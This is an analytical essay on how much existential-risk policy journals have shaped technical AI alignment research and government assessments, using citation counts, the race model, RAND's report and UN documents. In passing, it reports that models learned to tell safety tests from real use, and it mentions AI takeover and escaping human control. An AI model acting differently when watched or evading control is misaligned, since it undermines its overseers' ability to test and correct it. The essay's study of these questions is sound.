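Jehn and colleagues concluded that the field was "firmly established" but still "partially isolated from other research communities". Six years earlier, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) had written in their *Guest Editorial* for the special issue of *Foresight* that the study of existential risk was not yet an academic discipline in its own right. Both statements could be true, because a few institutes and a steady supply of papers may be enough for a research field, while a discipline normally has its own departments, degrees and journals.

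The evidence for calling the field "established" is mostly the number of papers and the range of their subjects. This shows that more people were writing about catastrophic risk, but not that other academics had accepted the work. Evidence of acceptance would include universities hiring people to work on the subject, or scholars with no connection to the institutes relying on its findings.

The researchers were also judging their own field. Three of the nine worked at the Cambridge centre and two at ALLFED, Denkenberger's food charity. Open Philanthropy paid for the research. Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors on the map, commented on drafts. People in this position have an obvious reason to say that their field has become established.

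They have less incentive to call the field isolated, male-dominated and too concentrated in two countries, so those criticisms deserve more weight. Their complaint about the dominance of AI is harder to judge. It can't have pleased a funder that had spent heavily on AI risk, but a charity that prepares for famine would benefit if donors paid more attention to other dangers. Some of the recommendations also predate the data. Kemp, one of the nine, and Cremer had already argued in 2021 that the field should become more diverse and learn from mainstream risk assessment.

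Other evidence also suggests that the work was partially isolated. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, commissioned a review of the field to help prepare a briefing note on extreme hazards. Lalitha Sundaram and Mani wrote the review and later published it as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These outside organisations therefore knew whom to ask, although Sundaram was another of the map's nine authors. By contrast, *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, a peer-reviewed call for collaboration, says these risks are still largely outside mainstream public health. Public health researchers should have been among the easiest to interest, particularly after COVID-19.

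### Whether the field needs its own journal

Jehn and colleagues thought *Futures* came closest to being the field's journal, but they objected to its broad scope, its paywall and its owner, Elsevier, which many scientists dislike. They suggested a new journal that would charge neither readers nor authors. They also acknowledged that the field might be too small for one, or that its members might do better to publish in other fields' journals and build connections there.

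Some researchers in neighbouring fields have their own journal. According to Penn Press' *Journal of Disaster Studies launches first open-access issue*, the new journal will appear twice a year and is the first to focus entirely on interdisciplinary disaster studies. Its editors come from several universities and more than one country, which makes it somewhat less likely to serve mainly one institute.

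A journal of catastrophic risk would make the work easier to find. Its editors could build a list of referees for subjects that *Futures* seldom handles, including machine learning, and could publish the referees' reports. But the likely referees would already belong to the field, and its likely readers would already take the subject seriously, as Bostrom's first readers did in 2002. Unless the editors worked hard to recruit outsiders, the journal would increase the field's isolation.

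A new journal would also start with no reputation. An official who trusts *Risk Analysis* because other risk specialists do would have no such reason to trust the new journal, and a young academic looking for a job might get little credit for publishing there. To earn a reputation, the journal would have to reject many papers, and the field may not produce enough for that. At *Foresight*'s recent acceptance rate of 18%, publishing 20 articles a year would require about 111 submissions. That is roughly three-quarters of the field's output in 2023, which included books, preprints and papers that mentioned catastrophe only briefly.

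Publishing in another field's journals gives authors more standing with that field's readers. An economist who doubts a paper on AI and extinction can't dismiss it as easily when an economics journal has accepted it. The referees are also more likely to find mistakes in how the paper uses the field's methods. But the papers end up scattered across journals, and authors have to persuade editors who may consider the subject out of scope, as Growiec and Prettner found.

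Reaching outsiders doesn't guarantee that they will use the work either. Jehn and colleagues published their map in *Earth System Dynamics*, a journal for scientists who study the planet's climate and other systems. In about a year, the article had more than 10,000 views on the journal's website, but Leuphana University's page for it showed only four citations in Scopus. A year is a short time for citations to accumulate, and nobody knows how many of the views came from Earth scientists rather than people already in the field.

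For work on AI, publishing in another field's outlets would mean submitting to machine learning conferences, which have had little room for essays. ICML made this a little easier in 2024 when it began accepting position papers, which argue for a view. Jehn and colleagues also suggested a curated collection of papers on a preprint site such as arXiv, with public reviews by invited experts. The reviews would show machine learning researchers whether anyone competent had checked the technical claims. Officials would probably still hesitate to cite a preprint, even one with good reviews.

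## Citation counts: what technical alignment research takes from these journals

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often technical alignment researchers cite the policy journals. Jehn and colleagues mapped catastrophic risk papers by their shared references, but their map leaves out most technical work. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations, partly because an author may cite a work without engaging with it. So the charge that technical researchers ignore these journals rests largely on impressions. But reference lists are public, so anyone can make a rough count.

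### When 1% is a fair share

Technical papers may cite policy journals rarely because those journals publish few relevant papers, not because researchers neglect them. Suppose ten technical papers have 30 references each, and 3 of the 300 are to policy journals. If policy journals published 50 of the 5,000 papers relevant to the subject, or 1%, then choosing references at random from the relevant literature would also give 3 citations in 300, on average.

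Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, allow for size by dividing the number of citations from one group of papers to another by the number of possible pairs:

p = citations from A to B / (papers in A × papers in B)

In the example, p is 3 / (10 × 50) = 0.006 for the policy journals and 297 / (10 × 4,950) = 0.006 for everything else, so a technical paper is as likely to cite a relevant article in *Futures* as a relevant one anywhere else. With one reference to policy journals instead of three, p would fall to 0.002, and the journals would receive a third of their proportional share of references.

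The hard part is deciding which papers are relevant. If the ten papers were about training methods, perhaps only 5 of the 50 policy articles would have any bearing on them, and 3 references would be generous. If they were about competition between countries to build advanced AI, policy journals might hold a fifth of the relevant work, and a fair share would be 60. Cunningham and Greene deal with this by predicting how much two research areas should cite each other, given how similar their papers are. If the areas cite each other much less than predicted, they call it a "knowledge gap". They tried the method on research into explaining AI systems' decisions and found that current topics made only limited use of the field's foundations in areas such as psychology and statistics. The method would also suit the policy journals well.

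### What the reference lists contain

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's long technical agenda for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The table covers about 460 of its references, alphabetically from AllenAI to OpenAI.

Three studies of the field provide a comparison. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications on the subject up to 2019, and the table covers the 23 surveys they listed on general AI safety, AI ethics and AI policy. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected and sorted alignment writing. The third is Roytburg and Miller's paper.

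"Policy journals" here means any journal of futures studies, risk analysis or general public policy, plus *AI & Society*. It excludes ethics journals and journals about a single industry, such as *Space Policy*.

| Work | References counted | Policy journals | AI conference papers and preprints | Books | Forum and personal blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues, 2020 | 23 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
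| Kirchner and colleagues, 2022 | 54 | 0 | at most 40 | 4 | about 10 |
| DeepMind agenda, 2025 | about 460 | 4 | about 230 | about 15 | about 25 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | 58 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The remaining references are to other journals, company websites, government documents and the like. Of the about 595 references in the four lists, 8 (1.3%) are to policy journals.

Only three of the 8 citations, out of about 595 in total (0.5%), are to work on superintelligence or global catastrophe. All three are among DeepMind's four, and Bostrom wrote or co-wrote each work: a 1998 article in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* on how soon superintelligence might arrive, a 2016 model of an AI race in *AI & Society*, and a 2019 article in *Global Policy* on technologies that could destroy civilization. DeepMind's other citation is to a review of discrimination in lending. Roytburg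 and Miller cite three articles on AI ethics in *AI & Society* and one on AI regulation in *Policy and Society*.

Other technical works cite the journals in a similar way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) recommends an article on human extinction from *Risk Analysis* and Bostrom's 2013 article from *Global Policy*. Both appear in its further reading on existential risk in general, which is separate from its list on AI. *AI Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2023), a large survey of the field, cites the race model.

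So the charge that such citations are rare is right, but that alone doesn't show they are rarer than one would expect. Going by Jehn and colleagues' map, fewer than 40 academic papers a year were on AI catastrophe, about one in seven of them in futures, risk or policy journals. Over six years, that is at most 240 papers, with about 34 in those journals. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on AI safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Those journals would then account for about 34 of 3,114 papers, or 1.1%, so a list of 460 references would contain about 5 of their articles on catastrophe. The DeepMind agenda has 3, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about one time in four.

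A lower estimate, however, would make DeepMind's 3 references more than a fair share. Bareis and colleagues' audit covered 81 papers on uncontrollable AI, and it cites seven in these journals that appear to be among the 81. Seven out of 2,955 is 0.24%, which implies about 1 in a list of 460 references.

These calculations are very rough. They leave out preprints and forum posts, and including those would lower the expected share further. DeepMind's list also includes many works on economics, computing and history that are unrelated to safety. The calculations can't rule out moderate neglect, but 3 references in a list of 460 aren't enough on their own to show neglect.

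### Citations in the other direction

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the policy journals cite technical work either, but some papers clearly cite more than a little. Baum's 2024 article in *Risk Analysis*, for example, relied heavily on published tests of language models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about international cooperation and deterrence, cites work on monitoring AI systems for deception and on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

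Policy papers probably cite technical research more often than technical papers cite them, because an author who wants to tell governments what AI might do has to describe AI, while an engineer can test a monitoring system without knowing what anyone has written about world government. A tenfold difference could simply reflect these different needs.

Citing technical writers also doesn't guarantee a balanced view of their field. Growiec and Prettner cite two sources to support an exaggerated claim of consensus, and a count would record both as links to technical research. Anyone counting these references should therefore note how each paper uses them, as well as where the cited work appeared.

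### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper on the AI race, is the best candidate for an exception to the general lack of interest. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated it as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report in 2013, then published it in *AI & Society* in 2016.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

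A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, so they have no reason to take risks. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Say there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d, which is then its chance of building a safe AI. If it holds back and lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore stay ahead as long as

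s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e.

The risk of disaster is highest when the leader's lead is narrow and enmity between rivals is high. A leader who is ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 when enmity is 1, so the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

The paper's surprising result is that information increases the danger. The next table shows the calculation for two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is random, with every value in the range equally likely. A wider range makes skill more important relative to risk-taking.

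| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, capability from 0 to 1 | Risk of disaster, capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows any capability | 50% | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Each knows both | 67% | 42% |

When neither team knows its own capability, cutting precautions slightly will probably not change who wins, so it may not be worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has to cut its precautions to stay in the race, which puts pressure on stronger teams to cut theirs. If both teams know they are nearly equal, a tiny cut could decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other. In the narrower range, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability, and keeping secrets from rivals would not help.

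Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's progress, which is useful to know because many people assume that openness makes a race safer. AI companies already know a good deal about one another's progress because they publish benchmark scores for their new models.

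But the model leaves out some of the main reasons for openness. Its teams can't negotiate, inspect each other's precautions or ask a government to enforce a limit, any of which might require knowing a rival's capability. The model is a good reason not to assume that transparency always helps, but it only weakly supports secrecy.

Other researchers took up the subject. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a paper on the dangers of rhetoric about an AI race at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, and both *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and *Against racing to AGI* cite it. In 2020 the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues published a related model in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, in which developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe conduct and copy whoever does best.

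The race model appears in two large technical reference lists, but this is weaker evidence of influence, since a paper may cite it only to support a sentence about competition. A paper that changed the model's assumptions and worked out the consequences would be making much more use of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated engagement between AI safety and AI ethics on a four-point scale, where a paper that cited the other field only in passing got a 2. A similar scale would help here. The race model probably reached technical researchers, but there is less evidence that it changed what they worked on.

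### Different work, with some overlap

The simplest explanation for the small numbers is that technical researchers are working on other problems. The DeepMind agenda names four areas of risk and focuses on technical approaches to two of them: people misusing AI, and AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It mostly sets aside "structural" risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, as in a race between companies.

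*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a more recent agenda, has similar priorities. It followed a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that are hard to reverse by further training. An article in *Foresight* on the long-term future of civilization would be of little use to researchers working on either problem.

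However, other parts of the Singapore agenda overlap with the policy journals. The contributors ask for thresholds that define an unacceptable level of risk, and for clear limits on abilities that could help an AI escape human control. They also ask how society should prepare for harm that developers fail to prevent. In 2026 they gave this last subject its own section, alongside risk assessment, system development and control. Risk analysts have studied acceptable risk and emergency planning for decades, so it would be a real loss if technical researchers overlooked their work.

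A better count would therefore compare passages within the same document. If those on thresholds and emergency planning cited policy journals much more often than those on model training, subject matter would explain most of the overall figure. If both cited them equally rarely, the overall figure would look more like neglect.

Technical authors look outside computer science when they need to. DeepMind's list includes Hobbes' *Leviathan*, banking rules, studies of airline deregulation and a *Space Policy* article on organisational failures at NASA, so they evidently don't object to social science or policy journals as such. They may find an account of a past disaster, such as the loss of a shuttle, more useful than a theory about one that has never happened.

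### Good papers or a famous author

Quality could also explain the pattern. If technical researchers judged papers on their merits, they would cite strong articles from the policy journals and ignore weak ones. The race model fits this explanation well. It is short and mathematical, its result is unexpected, and readers can check it without trusting the authors' predictions about AI.

Bostrom contributed to all three of DeepMind's references on superintelligence or catastrophe, and to one of the two articles that Critch and Krueger recommended. By 2016 he had also written a best-selling book on superintelligence. Baum had written more on catastrophic risk, including several articles on AI, but neither he nor Tony Barrett is the first author of anything in the same part of DeepMind's list.

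There are innocent explanations for this. Bostrom may have written better papers, or ones closer to what DeepMind's researchers needed. Authors also tend to cite what they already know, and almost everyone in the field knows Bostrom. We can't tell from the lists whether quality or fame explains the citations. One test would be to remove authors' names from a set of policy journal articles, ask machine learning researchers to grade them, and see whether the grades predicted technical citations better than the authors' reputations did.

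If fame matters more, the journals did even less to spread these ideas than the few citations suggest. Researchers looking for Bostrom's latest work would have found it wherever he published it. The journal would still have given them a stable version to cite, perhaps improved by refereeing.

### Ideas that arrived by another route

Technical researchers cite plenty of work on AI catastrophe from outside the policy journals. DeepMind's reference list includes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and three works cited as arXiv papers: Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, a survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about people slowly losing influence to AI systems. It also includes informal essays by Paul Christiano, who developed several of the main approaches to alignment, and by Ajeya Cotra, on how ordinary training methods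 might lead to an AI takeover.

Roytburg and Miller introduce the history of AI safety in a similar way. They cite *Superintelligence* and a TED talk for Bostrom's ideas, and the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for Yudkowsky's. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites Yudkowsky's older chapter on AI from *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a transcript of one of his talks.

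This makes it difficult to measure the journals' influence. A paper that cites *Superintelligence* may also draw on one of Bostrom's earlier articles without citing it. A paper that cites a policy journal article may likewise be using ideas from the book, because many of those articles drew heavily on it. Engineers who had read the book had little reason to cite a summary of it.

Methods can also reach alignment research this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum on the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting judgments anonymously. Delphi is one of the best-known techniques in futures studies, and *Futures* has published many articles on it, but the memorandum is an original source that predates the journal.

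Some authors at the catastrophic risk institutes also got more attention for work they published elsewhere. DeepMind's list includes Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's conference paper and a 2018 arXiv report on the malicious use of AI, whose many authors included Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre. It doesn't include Ó hÉigeartaigh's or Avin's work in *Futures*. Technical researchers may pay more attention to familiar outlets, but the topics also differed. The conference paper and the report were about AI, while the *Futures* papers were about catastrophic risk in general. A fair test would compare papers on similar questions by the same author, some on arXiv and some only in a journal.

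### A field that reads new papers and posts

Kirchner and colleagues show where alignment researchers were writing in 2022. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 papers from arXiv and 23 books, or about three forum posts for every arXiv paper. They found that the field was growing quickly and that its members shared ideas in several media to save time, which made the field hard for newcomers to follow.

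Kirchner and colleagues had no separate category for journals, so their figures don't measure how much alignment research appeared there. A forum post may also be only a few paragraphs long, so counts of posts and papers are hard to compare. Still, researchers who wrote mostly for forums and arXiv probably read mostly those too. Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 safety papers suggest that conferences have become more important since then, but informal writing hasn't disappeared. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites company research blogs, a Substack newsletter and even a short comment-style post from the Alignment Forum.

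Researchers did use journals when AI safety was defined more broadly. Juric and colleagues included subjects such as explaining a model's decisions and protecting it against misleading inputs, and about 40% of the documents they found were journal articles, while 48% were conference papers. The technical work was concentrated in computing journals, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249 articles. *AI & Society* and *Futures* were among the leading journals for AI ethics, with 32 and 17 articles, but neither was in the technical top five. Technical authors who used journals therefore had their own, and their normal reading would not have led them to *Futures*.

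Researchers in neighbouring fields also mostly cite their own discipline. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) found that about 80% of the citations made and received by natural language processing, the branch of computer science behind much of the work on chatbots, are to or from computer science. Linguistics, mathematics, psychology and social science account for a large part of the rest, leaving little for futures studies or risk analysis. A low rate of citation to the policy journals could reflect this habit and have little to do with their reputation.

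AI researchers also cite old papers much less than they used to. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that older works fell from 30% of references in arXiv's main AI category in 2013 to below 5% in 2022, while their share hardly changed in fields outside computer science. This particularly disadvantages the policy journals, because several of their best-known articles on catastrophe are more than ten years old. Slow review also uses up part of the short period in which AI researchers are likely to cite a paper.

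Age can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's researchers cited Hobbes from 1651 and Bostrom from 1998. Researchers will cite old works they consider classics, but they stop citing ordinary articles as those age, and most articles in any journal are ordinary.

These habits partly excuse technical researchers, but they can still lead to repeated work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that when neighbouring fields work separately, people in one may "rediscover" ideas that the other already has. An alignment researcher working out a new way to combine expert estimates could spend months on problems that Delphi users met decades ago.

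### How separate two neighbouring fields can be

Besides counting links between co-authors, Roytburg and Miller measured how easily someone in AI safety could reach someone in AI ethics through a chain of co-authors. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs from opposite sides were connected, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the same network. The division therefore makes contact harder but is far from cutting the two sides off from each other.

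One of their more dramatic findings, which suggests that contact between safety and ethics depends on a tiny group of go-betweens, is less impressive after the same kind of check. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled. For the best-connected 5%, the figures were 88% and 86%. Most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole research network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, and only a little comes from the division between safety and ethics.

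The policy journals need a similar baseline. Someone could count how many people who published on AI in these journals had also written technical papers, and compare the number with what random labels would produce. Miles Brundage, for example, reviewed *Superintelligence* for *Futures* and was first author on the report on malicious use that DeepMind cites. People like him could have carried ideas between the two groups without either group citing the other's journals. If there were many of them, the low citation counts would exaggerate the separation. If there were hardly any, the policy authors would have lacked both technical readers and colleagues who could tell them what those readers needed.

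## What governments and the public took from the journals

A refereed source is more useful to an official who has to defend a claim to a minister than to an engineer who can test the claim. Government documents are therefore a good place to look for evidence of any credibility that AI catastrophe research gained from policy journals.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The two officials gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a large American think tank, runs for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change,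 pandemics and supervolcanoes.

RAND's AI chapter lists 113 works. Two appeared in *AI & Society*, and none in *Futures*, *Foresight*, *Risk Analysis* or *Global Policy*. That share, 1.8%, is close to the 1.3% in the four reference lists from AI safety research, and the counts are too small for the difference to be meaningful. The chapter also lists about a dozen news and magazine articles, nine arXiv papers and six of RAND's own publications. RAND's researchers searched Scopus, which indexes the policy journals, so they could have found more of these journals' articles if they had wanted them.

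Willis and colleagues at RAND cite both *AI & Society* articles but make little use of either. They cite the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for the general point that competition makes developers hurry, not for its finding that information can make a race more dangerous. They cite Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's article on language model agents to support a sentence dividing AI risks into malicious use and systems that act against human goals.

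The chapter cites plenty of refereed work, mostly from computing, so refereeing was not the problem. This partly supports Thorstad's claim that peer review helps research reach officials, but it gives authors no reason to prefer a policy journal to a technical one.

RAND's assessment has a section on why it does not focus on probabilities, a question that Beard, Rowe, Fox and Baum had debated in *Futures* four years earlier. Surprisingly, its reference list contains nothing with Beard as first author and only two works led by Baum, on asteroids and on the long-term future of civilization. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, the assessment draws mainly on surveys of machine learning researchers. In the largest, the median estimate among 559 people was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity.

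Willis and colleagues were most sceptical about AI takeover. They found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, described accounts of how it might cause a catastrophe as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles", and wrote that little rigorous modelling existed. This was discouraging for researchers who had spent two decades publishing on the subject in academic journals, though RAND had at least assessed it.

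The support for the 30-year judgement is weak. The two sources cited are a *Nature* news article on AI consciousness and a machine learning paper arguing that apparently sudden jumps in models' abilities may come from how researchers measure them. Neither is about takeover. The two acknowledged peer reviewers are Debra Knopman, a policy researcher at RAND, and Baruch Fischhoff, a leading psychologist of risk. Neither specialises in machine learning, so RAND's review seems to have had the same gap in expertise that critics complain about in the policy journals.

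### What RAND did use

The policy journals contributed more to RAND's general chapters. Willis and colleagues drew on several articles from *Risk Analysis*, including one Willis co-wrote, to explain why people fear some dangers more than others. They took from these articles a list of things to tell decision-makers besides the number of likely deaths, such as how well scientists understand a risk and whether people can control their exposure. The articles were about risk in general, so they helped RAND describe the danger from AI but provided no evidence about AI.

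They also cited *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, the award-winning *Foresight* paper, when discussing how a collapse might lead to extinction. And they quoted a 2007 article from *Risk Analysis* in which Jason Matheny argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction was very unlikely. Matheny had since become RAND's president, and they thanked him for his advice. An article can influence a government without many citations if its author later has an important job. We can't tell how much the article helped Matheny get his.

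### Bostrom's two papers in *Global Policy*

The strongest case for the policy journals' influence on officials is probably Bostrom's 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each of them lived for a century, the future would contain

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) / 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

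Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. Few other policies could do as much good, so Bostrom concluded that people who care impartially about humanity should prioritise reducing existential risk. He proposed maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The expected benefit depends heavily on how many people the future will contain. Willis and colleagues mention an estimate of 80 trillion, which would reduce the benefit to 800,000 lives. That is still large, but no longer so much larger than what a good vaccination programme might achieve. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million in the risk of extinction, so a government couldn't tell whether a policy had reduced the risk by that much or increased it.

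RAND's researchers quote Bostrom's conclusion as an example of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most overall well-being. They then give several objections. The political scientist Joseph Nye complained of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and others worry that attention to extinction diverts money and political effort from people already suffering. The researchers didn't choose a side, and designed an assessment method that people with either view could accept.

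An official assessment took Bostrom's argument seriously without adopting it, and legitimacy guarantees no more than that. But publication in *Global Policy* may not be the reason. For the definition of existential risk, RAND's researchers cited Bostrom's 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the former transhumanist journal, and they also cited a page from his personal website. They seem to have cited Bostrom because of who he was, regardless of where he had published.

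Bostrom's 2019 article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is about dangerous inventions in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities, and governments would have struggled to stop them.

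Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that continued technological development will eventually produce a capability that will very probably devastate civilization unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom thinks states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate. He also thinks some people will always be willing to cause destruction, even if they suffer greatly for it. He therefore considers much stronger policing and global government. In one example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that authorities could monitor. He acknowledges that such a system could support tyranny, and he presents the hypothesis as something to investigate, not as an established fact.

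The conclusion follows fairly easily if the urn contains a black ball, but we can't learn from the history of technology whether it does. Not having drawn one yet is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody would be around to notice if we had drawn the worst kind. Critics can also reply that a world government with total surveillance would itself be a catastrophic risk.

This paper has left less of a trace in official documents. RAND's list includes at least six works that Bostrom wrote, co-wrote or co-edited, but not this one. Google DeepMind's technical agenda does cite it. An official who relied on it would soon have to answer questions about universal surveillance. *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (Hobson, 2023), published later in *Global Policy*, took a more sceptical view of the field's language of security. Hobson also noted that research centres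 on existential risk had attracted policymakers' attention and large donations, and that the concept was entering mainstream politics.

### The United Nations

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) provide a baseline from before AI became a major political subject. They searched the UN Digital Library and found 97 mentions of existential risks. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of these (69%), and the other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general. Diplomats had been discussing nuclear weapons since the UN's first months, so they did not learn of that danger from *Futures*. The paper, published in *Risk Analysis*, also urged the UN to do more, which makes it an attempt to reach officials through a policy journal.

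The UN's vocabulary then widened. A study for its disaster office defined existential risk as including both human extinction and "the irreversible end of development". The second part matters because people rarely mean it in ordinary speech, whereas Bostrom's definition had included something similar since 2002. The American law of 2022 follows his definition less closely, defining existential risk only as the potential for human extinction.

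In September 2024 world leaders adopted the UN's Pact for the Future, which warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". It came with a Global Digital Compact, which called for an international scientific panel on AI, and a Declaration on Future Generations. Oxford researchers had asked in 2017 for a declaration on the present generation's duty to manage risks for the future, but UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already adopted one on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997.

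The Pact has no bibliography, so nobody can count its references to policy journals. Its wording suggests that the field's terms had reached diplomats, but politicians use "existential" for many things. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, called climate change an existential threat. In 2023 Kamala Harris, then vice president, used the word to direct attention to the harms AI was already doing, which she said "also feel existential" to many people. Anyone who only counted uses of the word would take both as evidence of Bostrom's influence.

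### How AI risk became mainstream in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had used a system that could write essays and computer code. They no longer had to imagine what a capable AI might be like. In a June 2023 editorial quoted by Willis and colleagues, *Nature*'s editors wrote that people had discussed extinction by AI for years "on the fringes of the technology community", and that excitement about ChatGPT had made the idea mainstream. The editors thought this distracted from present harms. They placed the earlier discussion among technologists and did not mention the academic journals. Two decades of publication in those journals had evidently not made the subject respectable, at least to *Nature*.

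*Global existential risks*, a briefing published on 16 May 2023 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, described growing scepticism about existential risk research. It warned that controversies over some of the field's leading figures and donors might reduce its influence. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the largest donors, had collapsed six months earlier. Peer review offered little protection against such damage because the doubts were about the field's people and funding.

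Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected machine learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument, evidence or references, but it was persuasive because the people who had built the technology were warning that it might cause human extinction.

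Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September and attributed it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. RAND's researchers cited it too. One sentence from famous experts was much more useful to an official with a few minutes to speak than any article in *Futures*.

Prominent scientists soon set out the case at greater length. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. They posted the paper on arXiv in October, and *Science* published a version in 2024. Well-known scientists could now take the subject directly to a leading journal, but authors without their reputations had fewer options, as Growiec found.

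The public was less impressed than the politicians. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that the leading worries in Britain were climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%). AI was not an entirely niche concern, but it came well behind climate change and nuclear weapons. People had heard about those dangers for decades, so the ranking may reflect familiarity more than any judgement about the arguments.

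### What the warnings rested on in 2026

By then, governments had arranged a different kind of scientific authority. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England had asked for a regular review of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led a team of more than 100 experts in writing one such review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), but the experts kept full control of the content. An official who cites this review can say that governments helped to set it up and that specialists wrote it, a combination no policy journal can offer.

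The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary by BISI, a British think tank. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of those references are to policy journals. If the report cited them at the same rate as RAND's AI chapter, there would be about 26, but the two documents have different aims. BISI mostly picked out measurements from the report. About 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, AI agents had reached the top 5% in hacking competitions, and models had learned to tell safety tests from real use. Research of this kind usually comes from laboratories, testing institutes and computer scientists. The policy journals' essays and conceptual models would be more useful in a chapter on how society should respond.

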